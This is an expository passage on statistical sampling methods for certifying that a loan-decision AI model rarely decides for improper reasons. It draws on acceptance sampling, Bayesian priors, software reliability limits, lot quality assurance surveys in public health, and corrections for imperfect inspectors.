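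The saving depends on how many defects the limit allows, so a strict limit can reduce the number of inspections even for a large lot. At a limit of 0.01%, the lender's lot could contain ten defects, and 25,886 clean inspections would be enough instead of 29,956. A limit of one in a million allows less than one defect in 100,000 decisions, so the lot would have to contain none. To have a 95% chance of catching a single defect, the inspector would have to examine 95,000 decisions, and the result would apply only to this quarter's lot. To bound the model's rate on an open-ended stream of applications, the lender would still need about three million clean inspections.

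Vets face the same problem when a country importing live animals asks for tests on only a sample of the shipment. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a hypergeometric method for showing that disease is rarer than a chosen "design prevalence", which corresponds to the limit rate.

### From confidence to probability

The lender's 95% confidence after 299 clean inspections means that a bad lot would pass at most 5% of the time, not that this lot has a 95% chance of being good. Suppose 100 models go through the inspection, of which 90 have a wrong-reason rate of exactly 1% and ten never make a wrong-reason decision. All ten good models pass, along with four or five of the bad ones, so nearly a third of the models that pass are bad. If only ten of the 100 had been bad, that share would be about 0.5%, with the same inspection and the same 95%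 confidence.

Spencer and Kevan de Lopez (2017), in *Item-by-item sampling for promotional purposes*, consider an organisation that wants to advertise a 95% probability that its records meet a standard. They point out that a confidence interval cannot support such a claim. The organisation needs Bayesian statistics, which update a prior with the inspection results. The prior is a probability distribution describing what someone believes about the rate before inspection.

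The usual prior for a rate is a Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and *a* and *b* act roughly like counts of defects and sound decisions from earlier experience. If the inspector finds *x* defects in *n* decisions, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*). When *a* is 1 and the sample is clean, the probability that the rate exceeds *p*₁ is (1 − *p*₁)ᵇ⁺ⁿ. Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), all rates are equally likely, and a 1% limit requires 298 clean inspections, one fewer than under the classical formula.

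Other priors give very different answers. The table shows how many clean inspections it takes to reach a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%.

| Prior | Average rate before inspection | Clean inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 299) | 0.33% | 0 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 50% | 191 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 200 |
| Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior | 50% | 298 |
| Beta(5, 95) | 5% | 814 |

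Statisticians often use the uniform and Jeffreys priors to assume as little as possible, yet the number of clean inspections the two require differs by more than a hundred. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates close to zero, and a clean sample does little to offset that. If the inspector had found dozens of defects, the two priors would lead to almost the same conclusion. Someone who starts from a Beta(1, 299) prior already gives 95% probability to a rate below 1% and would pass the model without inspecting any decisions.

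Spencer and Kevan de Lopez applied the Bayesian approach to a small lot of 300 records with a 5% limit. They gave every possible number of incorrect records the same prior probability and found that 50 clean checks were enough, or 77 checks if one found an incorrect record. The hypergeometric formula also gives 50 clean checks, without any prior, if 16 incorrect records count as too many. They argue that a systematic fault could make any number of records wrong, so no prior other than equal probabilities is easy to justify. The same is true of a model that may have learned an improper rule.

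### Where testing becomes unaffordable

If each inspection takes a person ten minutes, certifying a 1% limit at 95% confidence takes 50 hours, and certifying a 0.1% limit takes 500. A limit of 0.01% takes about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, and a limit of one in a million takes about 280 years. Automated tests replace this labour with computing. If each inspection needs 120 runs of the model, as in the test with five altered letters, a limit of one in a million requires about 360 million runs.

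Engineers encountered this problem in aircraft software, where a common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered what an observer could conclude from testing without any failures. They assumed a constant failure rate and a prior that represents a special kind of complete ignorance about it. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is then

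*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it would need a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. Similarly, under the uniform prior, a loan model with 299 clean decisions has about an even chance of making the next 299 without a defect.

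Repairing faults as they appear helps, but with diminishing returns. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so each later repair usually removes a rarer fault and improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command-and-control system whose developers fixed faults during testing. After the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times.

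Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

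The best-known calculation of this kind is for self-driving cars and comes from *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). It starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars did have fatal accidents, but at a rate 20% below the human one, showing the difference would take about five billion miles. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rate.

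Whether testing is practical depends on how many prompts testers can run as well as on the rate. Kaur supposes that testers can run 100,000 independent prompts and want to distinguish a given harm rate from a rate half as high. A clean result at least halves the odds in favour of the higher rate only if that rate is above roughly one in 70,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

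### Adding evidence from outside the test

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that the RAND calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. For example, part of the car's safety may come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means. Using that knowledge requires a prior, but people rarely have grounds for a complete distribution. When tests find few or no failures, the details they invent to complete it can determine the result.

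Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial belief. An assessor states a confidence θ that the system meets an engineering goal, a failure rate of ε or lower. The method then adopts the least favourable prior that fits this statement. For clean tests, it puts probability θ at the goal itself and the rest practically at the limit rate. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the rate is below the limit is at least

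θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*₁)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure, to be 95% sure that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. By the same formula, a lender with a limit of 1% and a goal of 0.01% needs 76 clean inspections if prior confidence is 90% and 517 if it is 10%, compared with 299 under the classical plan.

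With only this partial belief, no amount of clean testing supports a bound stricter than the goal, and one failure can greatly increase the testing needed. In an example with a single death and a stricter limit, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

The prior confidence also needs a justification. For example, a lender worried about tone could have a simple program remove the applicant's letter before the application reaches the model. Engineers can check this program directly, so it gives strong grounds for believing that the letter's tone can't affect the decision. It doesn't prevent other improper considerations from affecting it.

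A good record with earlier models is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no opinion about a development method, and sees it succeed *n* times out of *n*, should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give a probability of 90%. If success means a wrong-reason rate below 0.01%, showing each success by testing alone would take 29,956 clean inspections. They add that the calculation is probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

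They also describe designing the surrounding system to tolerate software failures, so that such strong evidence isn't needed. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants that required greater safety needed separate protection. The lender could likewise have a person review every rejection, and then certify the model to a limit it can feasibly test.

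Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish extremely low failure rates for a system that rarely has to act but takes little time to test. In their flight example, the expected testing time falls from 1.1 million years to 16 days if the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. A lender can similarly run a loan model on millions of past or invented applications without waiting for new customers. But Butler and Finelli warn that testers must also determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

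In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier argument and agreed that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible. They wrote that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show, but that as tests grow, doubts about the "test oracle", the procedure that decides whether each result is correct, matter more. The lender's oracle has to judge the reasons behind a decision, which is harder than checking an answer. Even if it made only one mistake per 100,000 inspections, it would give about 30 wrong verdicts in three million, ten times the three defects expected from a model with a true defect rate of one in a million.

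## How should a plan balance passing a bad model against failing a good one?

Suppose the lender tightens its limit from 1% to 0.1%. A zero-failure plan then requires 2,995 inspections with no defects. A model with a true wrong-reason rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, would still fail this plan about 26% of the time (1 − 0.9999²⁹⁹⁵). This happens because zero-failure plans control only the consumer's risk, the chance of passing a model at the limit rate, and not the producer's risk, the chance of failing a good model. To control both, the lender has to inspect more decisions and tolerate a few defects.

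### Two-point plans

A two-point plan starts from two rates. A model at the limit rate *p*₁ should pass with probability at most β, and a model at the good rate *p*₀ should fail with probability at most α. If *X* is the number of defects in a sample of *n* decisions and *c* is the acceptance number, the plan has to satisfy

P(*X* ≤ *c*) ≤ β when the true rate is *p*₁

P(*X* ≤ *c*) ≥ 1 − α when the true rate is *p*₀

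For independent draws, P(*X* ≤ *c*) is the same binomial sum as in the Clopper-Pearson bound. A short search finds *n* and *c*, since no formula gives them directly. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual search. It starts at *c* = 0 and finds the largest sample that keeps the producer's risk within α and the smallest that keeps the consumer's risk within β. If the consumer's risk requires a larger sample than the producer's risk allows, no sample size works for *c* = 0, and the search moves on to *c* = 1, and so on.

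With a good rate of 0.01%, a limit of 0.1% and both risks at 5%, the search ends at *c* = 2:

| Acceptance number | Largest sample that protects a good model | Smallest sample that catches a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 3,550 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 8,180 | 6,294 |

So the lender inspects about 6,300 decisions and passes the model if no more than two are defective. At ten minutes each, that takes about 1,050 hours instead of 500, but it reduces the chance of failing the model with the 0.01% defect rate from 26% to 2.6%.

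The zero-failure plan and the larger plan, which allows up to two wrong-reason decisions, both pass a model at the limit rate 5% of the time, but the larger plan is stricter with models that are worse than the limit. *Statistical Quality Control*, a textbook, attributes the habit of demanding perfect samples to "the illusion that if the sample is perfect, the lot will be perfect". A zero-failure plan still makes sense for a developer who expects a rate far below the limit. At 95% confidence, it keeps the producer's risk (the chance of failing a good model) under 5% for models whose rate is less than about 1/58 of the limit.

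The two risks don't have to be equal. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on factory inspection, gives customary values of 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's, which favours the producer. For a loan model, the consumer's risk falls on applicants, while the lender and the developer bear most of the producer's risk, so there is a good case for reversing the custom. If the lender accepts failing a good model 10% of the time, *c* = 1 is enough and the sample shrinks to about 4,740.

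### The operating characteristic curve

A plan's operating characteristic curve shows the probability of passing at every possible rate of wrong-reason behaviour, so it describes the plan more fully than two points can. Engineers at the Bell Telephone Laboratories used such curves in the 1920s and called them "probability of acceptance curves". According to *Statistical Quality Control*, the current name came from Colonel H. H. Zornig, who directed an American ballistics laboratory shortly before the Second World War.

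| True wrong-reason rate | Passes with 2,995 inspections, no defects allowed | Passes with 6,294 inspections, two defects allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.02% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.03% | 41% | 71% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

The zero-failure curve falls fastest at the lowest rates, where the best models are. The curve for the larger plan stays close to 100% at very low rates, drops steeply through the middle and then flattens out near zero. An ideal curve would drop straight from 100% to zero at the limit, so that every model below it passes and every model above it fails, but only a complete and error-free inspection of the lot can produce one.

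The plan guarantees neither a pass nor a fail for a model whose rate is between the good rate and the limit. For example, a model with a rate of about 0.042% passes the larger plan half the time. The certificate is still valid when such a model passes, because its rate is below the limit. But a pass is weak evidence that a model has reached the good rate, and a fail doesn't prove that it has exceeded the limit.

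The lender can narrow the zone only by inspecting far more decisions. If the good rate is 0.02% instead of 0.01%, the plan needs about 9,150 inspections and allows four defects. If it is 0.05%, half the limit, the plan needs about 31,400 inspections and allows 22 defects. A developer whose model is that close to the limit might do better to spend the money improving the model.

Klie and colleagues tested such plans on examples that people had labelled for training models. They treated a batch of labelled examples as the lot and a wrongly labelled example as a defect. They then simulated inspections of two well-known text collections whose errors others had already counted. In CoNLL 2003, which marks names in text, 6.42% of the sentences had errors. In IMDB, which labels text as positive or negative, 2.01% did. For each collection, they ran 1,000 simulations under a strict plan (good rate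 1%, limit 3%) and a relaxed one (good rate 2%, limit 5%).

Both plans rejected CoNLL almost every time. The strict plan was inconsistent on IMDB, whose error rate lies in the middle of that plan's undecided zone. IMDB's error rate was almost exactly the relaxed plan's good rate, and most versions of that plan usually accepted IMDB.

The paper's main claim is that acceptance sampling needs up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. The largest reductions come from plans that can stop early. With one fixed sample, the strict plan for CoNLL took 585 inspections, while a confidence interval of one percentage point either side of the estimate took 803 or 1,389, depending on the error rate assumed beforehand. But the relaxed plan for IMDB took 305, more than the 260 for the interval that needed fewer inspections. The comparison is also loose because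 an interval's width and a plan's two risks are different kinds of guarantee. The study does show that machine-learning teams can apply factory methods to batches of judgements, although an expert can check a label against the text far more easily than an inspector can find out why a model rejected a loan.

### Acceptable quality or limiting quality

Published tables offer a lender ready-made plans, but the best-known ones start from the good rate, which is the wrong one for the lender's purpose. The US military's wartime inspection schemes grew into a standard called MIL-STD-105. The user looks up the lot size and an "acceptable quality level" (AQL), which serves as the good rate, and reads off a sample size and an acceptance number. The Army dropped the standard in 1995, but its American and international successors keep the same structure. The international one, ISO's *Sampling procedures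 for inspection by attributes* (2026), reached its third edition in January 2026.

*Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example from the American version. For lots of 1,201 to 3,200 items and an AQL of 1.5%, the normal plan is to inspect 125 items and accept the lot if at most five are defective. By the binomial formula, a lot with 7.3% defective items still passes one time in ten, and a pass shows with 95% confidence only that the defect rate is below about 8.2%. A reader who sees "inspected to 1.5%" on a certificate could easily assume much stronger protection.

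These standards make up for the weakness of single plans by applying the plans to a long series of lots. When lots fail, switching rules move the inspector to a tightened plan, and a supplier who keeps sending poor goods gets more of them back. ISO says the purpose is to put "economic and psychological pressure" on the producer to keep average quality at the agreed level, while limiting the buyer's risk of accepting an occasional poor lot.

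Using the results from earlier lots also reduces the number of inspections. In another example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a scheme for an AQL of 1% switches between samples of 50 and 80, allowing one defect in each. Over a long series of lots, it passes 95% of those with 0.5% defects and 10% of those with 2.85%. A single plan with the same pass rates at those two defect levels would need a sample of 233. But *Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that buyers lose these benefits if they take a plan from the tables and ignore the switching rules.

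A company that certifies one version of a model usually has no such series. Even if it has inspected earlier versions, retraining may have changed how the model makes decisions, so those results are weaker evidence than a steady production line's would be. The lender therefore needs a plan indexed to the limit rate, which fixes the chance that a bad lot passes this particular inspection. ISO's separate standard for isolated lots, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), uses "limiting quality" as its index. Its withdrawn predecessor, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1985), usually kept the consumer's risk below 10% and always below 13%. A lender who wants a risk of 5% is better off calculating a plan directly.

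Plans indexed to the limit are as old as the field. Dodge and Romig drew up two sets of tables at Bell in the late 1920s and early 1930s. Both assume that the inspector replaces every defective item found and, if a lot fails, goes through all the rest of it. One set fixes the worst lot that should rarely pass, called the lot tolerance percent defective, and minimises the average number of inspections. The other fixes the highest average defect rate that can remain after the corrections:

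average outgoing rate = *P*ₐ × *p* × (*N* − *n*) / *N*

Here *P*ₐ is the probability that a lot passes, *p* is the incoming defect rate and *N* is the size of the lot. The result is low when *p* is low, because there are few defects, and when *p* is high, because most lots fail and the inspector removes their defects. It peaks in between, at about 2.7% for lots of 2,000 with 50 items inspected and two defects allowed.

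The lender could do something similar by having people redo every decision in a quarter's lot whenever the lot fails. That would limit the average rate over many quarters, but it would not give the same assurance about any one quarter. It would also be very expensive, since a failed lot contains 100,000 decisions.

### Many lots, small samples

Unlike a factory with one large shipment, a health ministry that runs hundreds of clinics needs to know which ones require attention, and it can't afford a large sample from each. Health researchers adapted acceptance sampling for this in the mid-1980s and called it lot quality assurance sampling (LQAS), as *Are Patent Medicine Vendors Effective Agents in Malaria Control?* recounts. Each clinic, district or village is a lot with its own small sample, and the number of failures that decides whether a lot passes is called the decision rule.

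In Malawi, supervisors visited every HIV clinic each quarter and compared all the patients' treatment cards with the clinic's register. Hedt-Gauthier, Tenthani and colleagues (2012), in *Improving data quality and supervision of antiretroviral therapy sites in Malawi*, tested whether supervisors could use a sample to identify the clinics that needed this full check. They defined good records as at least 95% agreement between cards and register, and poor records as 85% or less. They accepted a 10% risk of failing a clinic with 95% agreement and a 5% risk of passing one with 85%. This is a two-point plan with a good rate of 5% and a limit rate of 15%. It requires 76 records per clinic, and a clinic fails if seven or more contain discrepancies.

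The researchers tried the rule at 19 clinics and compared it with the supervisors' usual full review. They used the full review at the three clinics with fewer than 76 patients. All 16 clinics with good records passed, and the only one with poor records failed. Of the two clinics in the undecided zone, one passed and one failed. Reviewing records in full only at the failed clinics would have cut the time from 28.5 hours to about 8. However, because only one clinic had poor records, the study provides little evidence of how reliably the rule catches such clinics.

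The rule hardly improved the combined totals for the 19 clinics, because only two clinics failed and would have had all their records reviewed. Patients who had abandoned treatment were undercounted by 5.6% without any review and by 5.8% under the rule. A stricter rule that failed clinics at three discrepancies roughly halved most of the errors and took just over 13 hours. Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues still recommended the original rule for large public clinics. They advised full reviews at clinics with fewer than 500 patients, where errors are often more common and a complete check is quick. They also advised reviewing the records of all newly registered patients, since 15% of new registrations had errors.

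### Misclassified areas and the Bayesian reply

Many LQAS surveys divide areas into good and bad even when most areas lie in the undecided zone. In *Interpreting results of cluster surveys in emergency settings*, Bilukha and Blanton (2008) criticised a survey design that classified areas by whether at least 10% of their young children were acutely malnourished. The design sampled 198 children and classified an area as under 10% only if it found 13 or fewer cases. It would misclassify an area as 10% or above 30% of the time if the true rate were 6%, 52% of the time at 7%, and 72% of the time at 8%. Each mistake could send millions of dollars of food aid to an area that needed it less than others.

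These errors follow from the design, which is meant to separate areas at 5% from areas at 10%. The more serious mistake is labelling every area with 14 to 25 cases in its sample "10% or more", because the data can't establish at the chosen confidence level whether the true rate in those areas is above or below 10%.

The label can also overstate what a pass shows. *New tools for evaluating LQAS survey designs* (Hund, 2014) discusses a survey in Nepal with a target of 65% of mothers knowing how to prepare a rehydration drink for sick children. Health workers tested 19 mothers in each of seven areas, and an area counted as meeting the target if ten or more prepared the drink correctly. An area where only half of all mothers could do this would pass half the time. The plan's lower threshold was 35%, so at its stated risk a pass was evidence that more than 35% of mothers could prepare the drink,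 not that 65% could. Rhoda, Fernandez and colleagues (2010) objected that some LQAS training materials promote designs biased towards finding that a programme has succeeded, against the interests of the people it serves. A developer who tests a model against a limit of 1% and then advertises the good rate of 0.1% would be overstating the result in the same way.

Bilukha and Blanton wanted survey teams to report the probability that the true rate exceeds the threshold. Olives and Pagano (2010), in *Bayes-LQAS*, replied that this probability requires a prior, which Bilukha and Blanton had not supplied. They then worked out a Bayesian version of nearly the same survey, with 200 children and areas classed as high if they had 14 or more cases. Under a prior that put most areas below 30% malnutrition, an area classed as high had just over an 80% chance of a true rate of 10% or more, and its rate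 was almost certainly above 5%. A survey team that cared only about the 10% line should raise the cut-off from 14 cases to 17 or 20, depending on the prior, because a team that expects low malnutrition should want more evidence before concluding that it is high.

Hund accepts that decision-makers need these probabilities but doubts that anyone can choose the prior well enough to base the whole plan on it. In public health, the spread of true rates across areas changes over time, and measuring it is often the reason for the survey. Even a flat prior, which assumes that all rates are equally likely, does harm here. In ordinary Bayesian analysis the data can outweigh that assumption, but a plan must fix its decision rule before any data exist, so the assumption directly affects the rule.

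Hund instead proposes keeping the classical plan and calculating how likely its verdicts are to be correct under several plausible priors. For passing areas in the Nepal survey, that probability depends heavily on whether mothers' knowledge had improved since the previous round. If it had not, only 24% of the areas that passed would have reached 65% coverage. If average coverage had risen by 15 percentage points, 73% would have. In both cases, areas that failed were very likely below 65%.

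A plan can also handle the undecided zone by sorting lots into more than two groups. *Multiple Category-Lot Quality Assurance Sampling* uses two cut-offs instead of one to sort communities into low, medium and high levels of a parasitic infection. A lender could likewise keep a middle verdict for models that need more inspection before a decision, provided that it sets the rules for that inspection in advance.

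### One lot per task, customer or release

A company that supplies a loan model to 40 lenders could treat all their decisions as one lot. But if one lender had a wrong-reason rate of 4%, the others had none, and all had the same number of applications, the overall rate would be only 0.1%. A certificate for the whole lot would be true but wouldn't help that lender's applicants. The same applies to a model that performs 40 different tasks. To make a promise to each lender, the supplier would have to treat each lender's decisions as a separate lot and sample them separately.

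The supplier would need 76 inspections per customer under the Malawi plan, or 3,040 in total. The plan would find customers for whom the model goes badly wrong, so the supplier could look at those first, but a pass would show only that the rate was below 15%. For a limit of 1% and a good rate of 0.1%, the supplier would need 628 inspections per customer, or 25,120 in total, with two defects allowed per customer.

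Suppose the model's rate is 0.1% for 36 of the customers and 1% for the other four. With a zero-failure plan of 299 inspections each, about nine of the good lots fail, along with nearly all four bad ones. Roughly 70% of the alarms are then false, and the supplier's engineers will soon stop taking them seriously. With the two-point plan, about one good lot fails, and only about 20% of the alarms are false. This proportion depends on the mix of customers, so Hund recommends trying several mixes. It is also easy to confuse with the risks built into a plan. Klie and colleagues at one point describe β as the chance that an accepted batch has an error rate below the good rate, when it is actually the chance that a batch at the limit gets accepted.

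The supplier should also avoid the common practice of inspecting a fixed percentage of every customer's decisions. In an example from *Statistical Quality Control*, 4% of items are defective, and an inspector checks 10% of each lot and rejects the lot if any checked item is defective. A lot of 50 passes 81% of the time, while a lot of 1,000 passes less than 2% of the time. Protection depends mainly on the number of items inspected, so customers with 5,000 decisions and customers with 500,000 need samples of almost the same size.

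Each new release of a model counts as a new lot, so a developer could keep resubmitting a bad model until it passes. Suppose a model's rate of wrong-reason decisions is exactly at the limit, and the developer submits ten trivially changed versions, each for a fresh inspection at 95% confidence. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Anyone relying on the certificate therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed and what the developer changed after each failure.

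## What happens to the number when inspectors make mistakes?

All the sample sizes so far assume that inspectors catch every wrong-reason decision and never flag a sound one. Real inspectors miss some wrong-reason decisions, which makes the model look better than it is, and raise false alarms about sound ones, which makes it look worse. A larger sample can make up for the misses, but only if the lender knows roughly how often they happen. False alarms need a different remedy, because they can easily outnumber the real wrong-reason decisions when those are rare.

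### What the inspector counts

Let Se be an inspection's sensitivity (the share of defects it flags) and Sp its specificity (the share of sound decisions it clears). A randomly chosen decision is defective with probability *p*, and the inspection then flags it with probability Se. It is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and the inspection then flags it by mistake with probability 1 − Sp. Adding the two gives

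flagged rate = Se × *p* + (1 − Sp)(1 − *p*)

Suppose the lender's inspection has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.5%, and the model's true wrong-reason rate is 0.1%. The inspector will flag about 0.56% of all decisions, with real defects making up 0.06% of all decisions and false alarms 0.50%. The flagged rate is more than five times the true rate, even though the inspection misses four in ten defects.

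### Missed defects

If the inspection raises no false alarms, the flagged rate is just Se × *p*. The zero-failure formula then works as before, with Se × *p*₁ in place of the limit rate:

*n* ≥ ln β / ln(1 − Se × *p*₁) ≈ 3 / (Se × *p*₁)

Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, gives the same formula for vets who test animals for disease. At 95% confidence it produces these sample sizes:

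| Sensitivity | Clean inspections, 1% limit | Clean inspections, 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 80% | 373 | 3,744 |
| 60% | 498 | 4,992 |
| 20% | 1,497 | 14,978 |
| 5% | 5,990 | 59,914 |

A clean sample bounds only the defect rate multiplied by the inspector's sensitivity. If the lender gets 4,992 clean results, that product is below 0.06% with 95% confidence. The defect rate is then below 0.1% if the sensitivity is 60%, below 0.3% if it is 20%, and below 6% if it is 1%. If nobody can rule out a sensitivity of zero, no sample size can bound the defect rate. The inspector who checks for tone and religion is in this position when the model relies on postcodes.

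When the limit is strict, even inspecting every decision may not be enough to certify the lot if the inspection misses too many defects. A limit of 0.01% allows ten defects in the lender's 100,000 decisions. At 20% sensitivity, an inspector who examined all 100,000 would still have an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of missing all ten, which is more than the 5% allowed. At 60% sensitivity, certification is possible, but it takes about 43,100 clean inspections instead of 25,886, by Sergeant's approximation for finite populations. Inspecting the same decisions twice helps only if the misses are random, because a method that can't detect a certain kind of defect will miss it again.

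### False alarms

In 10,000 decisions containing ten defects, the lender's inspection would flag six of the defects and about 50 of the 9,990 sound decisions, so only about one flag in nine would be genuine. A zero-failure plan can't work here, because even a model with no defects would have less than a one in ten billion chance of getting through 4,992 inspections without a false alarm.

The lender could instead raise the acceptance number to allow for the expected false alarms. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* (Handali and Pawitan, 2012) does this for a tapeworm that infects people and pigs. They wanted 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of people were infected, using a blood test with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 96%. An area passes a survey of 500 people if fewer than 15 test positive. But an area with no infection would produce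 20 false positives on average, so it would pass only 15% of the time. To give an uninfected area an 80% chance of passing, the survey needs about 5,000 people. With a specificity of 98%, as they assumed for the pig test, about 2,575 are enough. A test with the same sensitivity and no false alarms would need 488 by the zero-failure formula.

The lender's limit of 0.1% is ten times stricter. By a standard calculation, a defect-free model would need about 160,000 inspections, more than the whole lot, to have a 95% chance of passing. The lender would also have to know the specificity almost exactly, because a model at the limit adds only 0.06 percentage points to the flagged rate. If the specificity were 99.6% instead of 99.5%, the drop in false alarms would more than cancel that increase, and the inspector would see fewer flags than expected from a defect-free model at 99.5%.

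### Confirming every flag

Where an infection is absent or rare, vets usually avoid this problem by investigating every positive until they have confirmed it or ruled it out. A review of methods for showing that cattle are free of an infection (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) explains that most such work therefore treats specificity as perfect. That assumption is unsafe if nobody follows up the positives, or if the disease is common.

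The lender can do the same with a quick inspection followed by a slower one. A judge model screens all 10,000 decisions, and an inspector then reruns each flagged application 120 times with altered letters. Checking 56 flags this way takes 6,720 runs of the loan model, compared with 1.2 million for the whole sample. Any flag that the inspector can't resolve should count as a defect, since otherwise a pass could depend on how readily the inspector dismisses flags.

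Confirming defects with a stronger inspection increases the sample needed, because that inspection will sometimes clear a real defect. Sergeant's rule for tests in series is to multiply their sensitivities. If the screen catches 60% of defects and the follow-up confirms 90% of those, the combined sensitivity is 54%, and the sample for a 0.1% limit grows from 4,992 to 5,547. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US Department of Agriculture's animal health service (USDA APHIS), also warns that a protocol with almost no false positives has a lower sensitivity, which the sample size has to allow for.

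Confirmation also cannot find the four defects that the screen missed, because only flagged decisions reach the second stage. Rechecking a random 200 of the roughly 9,944 cleared decisions would still miss all four defects 92% of the time.

A better way to catch them is to screen every decision with two inspections and follow up a flag from either. If each inspection catches 60% of defects, the two together catch 84% when their misses are independent, but still only 60% when they miss the same defects. Cameron, in *Principles for the Design and Conduct of Surveys*, a set of standards for Australian and New Zealand fish farming, notes that the usual formulas for combining tests wrongly assume independence. He advises choosing tests that work in different ways, such as one that looks for tissue damage and one that detects the microbe. For the lender, that would mean pairing a judge model that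 reads the reasoning with a test that changes the letter, rather than with a second judge that reads the same text.

### Freedom from disease

Vets have a general method that handles missed defects, false alarms and small lots together. Most earlier surveys to show that a herd or country was free of a disease assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease* (Cameron and Baldock, 1998) gives an exact formula that needs neither assumption.

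The calculation assumes that the disease is present at the design prevalence, or limit rate. For a given sample size, the hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of drawing each possible number of infected animals. For each of those numbers, the test's sensitivity determines the probabilities of true positives, and its specificity those of false positives. Summing over all the combinations gives the probability of each possible count of positives from a herd at the limit. The vet then looks for a sample size and a cut-point such that a herd at the limit would rarely produce a count at or below the cut-point. According to Stevenson, a vet who finds such a count can be 95% confident that prevalence is below the design value. Ausvet's free online calculator, *FreeCalc*, does the arithmetic.

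The lender could use it directly by entering decisions instead of animals. For a lot of 1,000 decisions with a 1% limit, perfect inspection required 258 clean results. With 60% sensitivity and confirmation of every flag, the number rises to about 430.

The method also puts the burden of proof on the country. Scientific tests usually start by assuming there is no effect, but Cameron explains that this method starts by assuming disease is present. A country counts as infected until it produces enough evidence otherwise, so it can't be declared free of disease on the basis of a small or careless survey. He sets the standard at 95% confidence, however the country reaches it.

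One part of the veterinary argument does not apply to the lender's model. Cameron discusses a virus that shrimp pass to their offspring. If any of a batch of young shrimp were infected, a fairly high proportion would be, so showing that fewer than 1% are infected is good evidence that none are. A model that uses a bad reason may use it only rarely, so a pass does not give the lender similarly good evidence that the model never uses one.

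### Correcting the count

So far the aim has been to pass or fail a model. An inspector who wants to estimate the defect rate from imperfect flags can solve the flagged-rate equation for *p*:

*p̂* = (flagged rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. If the lender's inspector flags 56 of 10,000 decisions, the estimator gives 0.0006/0.595, or about 0.1%, which is correct.

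When defects are rare, the estimate varies widely by chance. The number of flags will often fall anywhere between 41 and 71, which gives estimates from −0.15% to 0.35%. The true rate can't be negative, but Sergeant notes that the formula gives a negative result whenever there are fewer flags than the assumed specificity implies.

Errors in the assumed sensitivity and specificity widen the range further. Sergeant gives an approximate variance that includes both:

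variance = [*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + Se(1 − Se)*p̂*²/*M* + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − *p̂*)²/*R*] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

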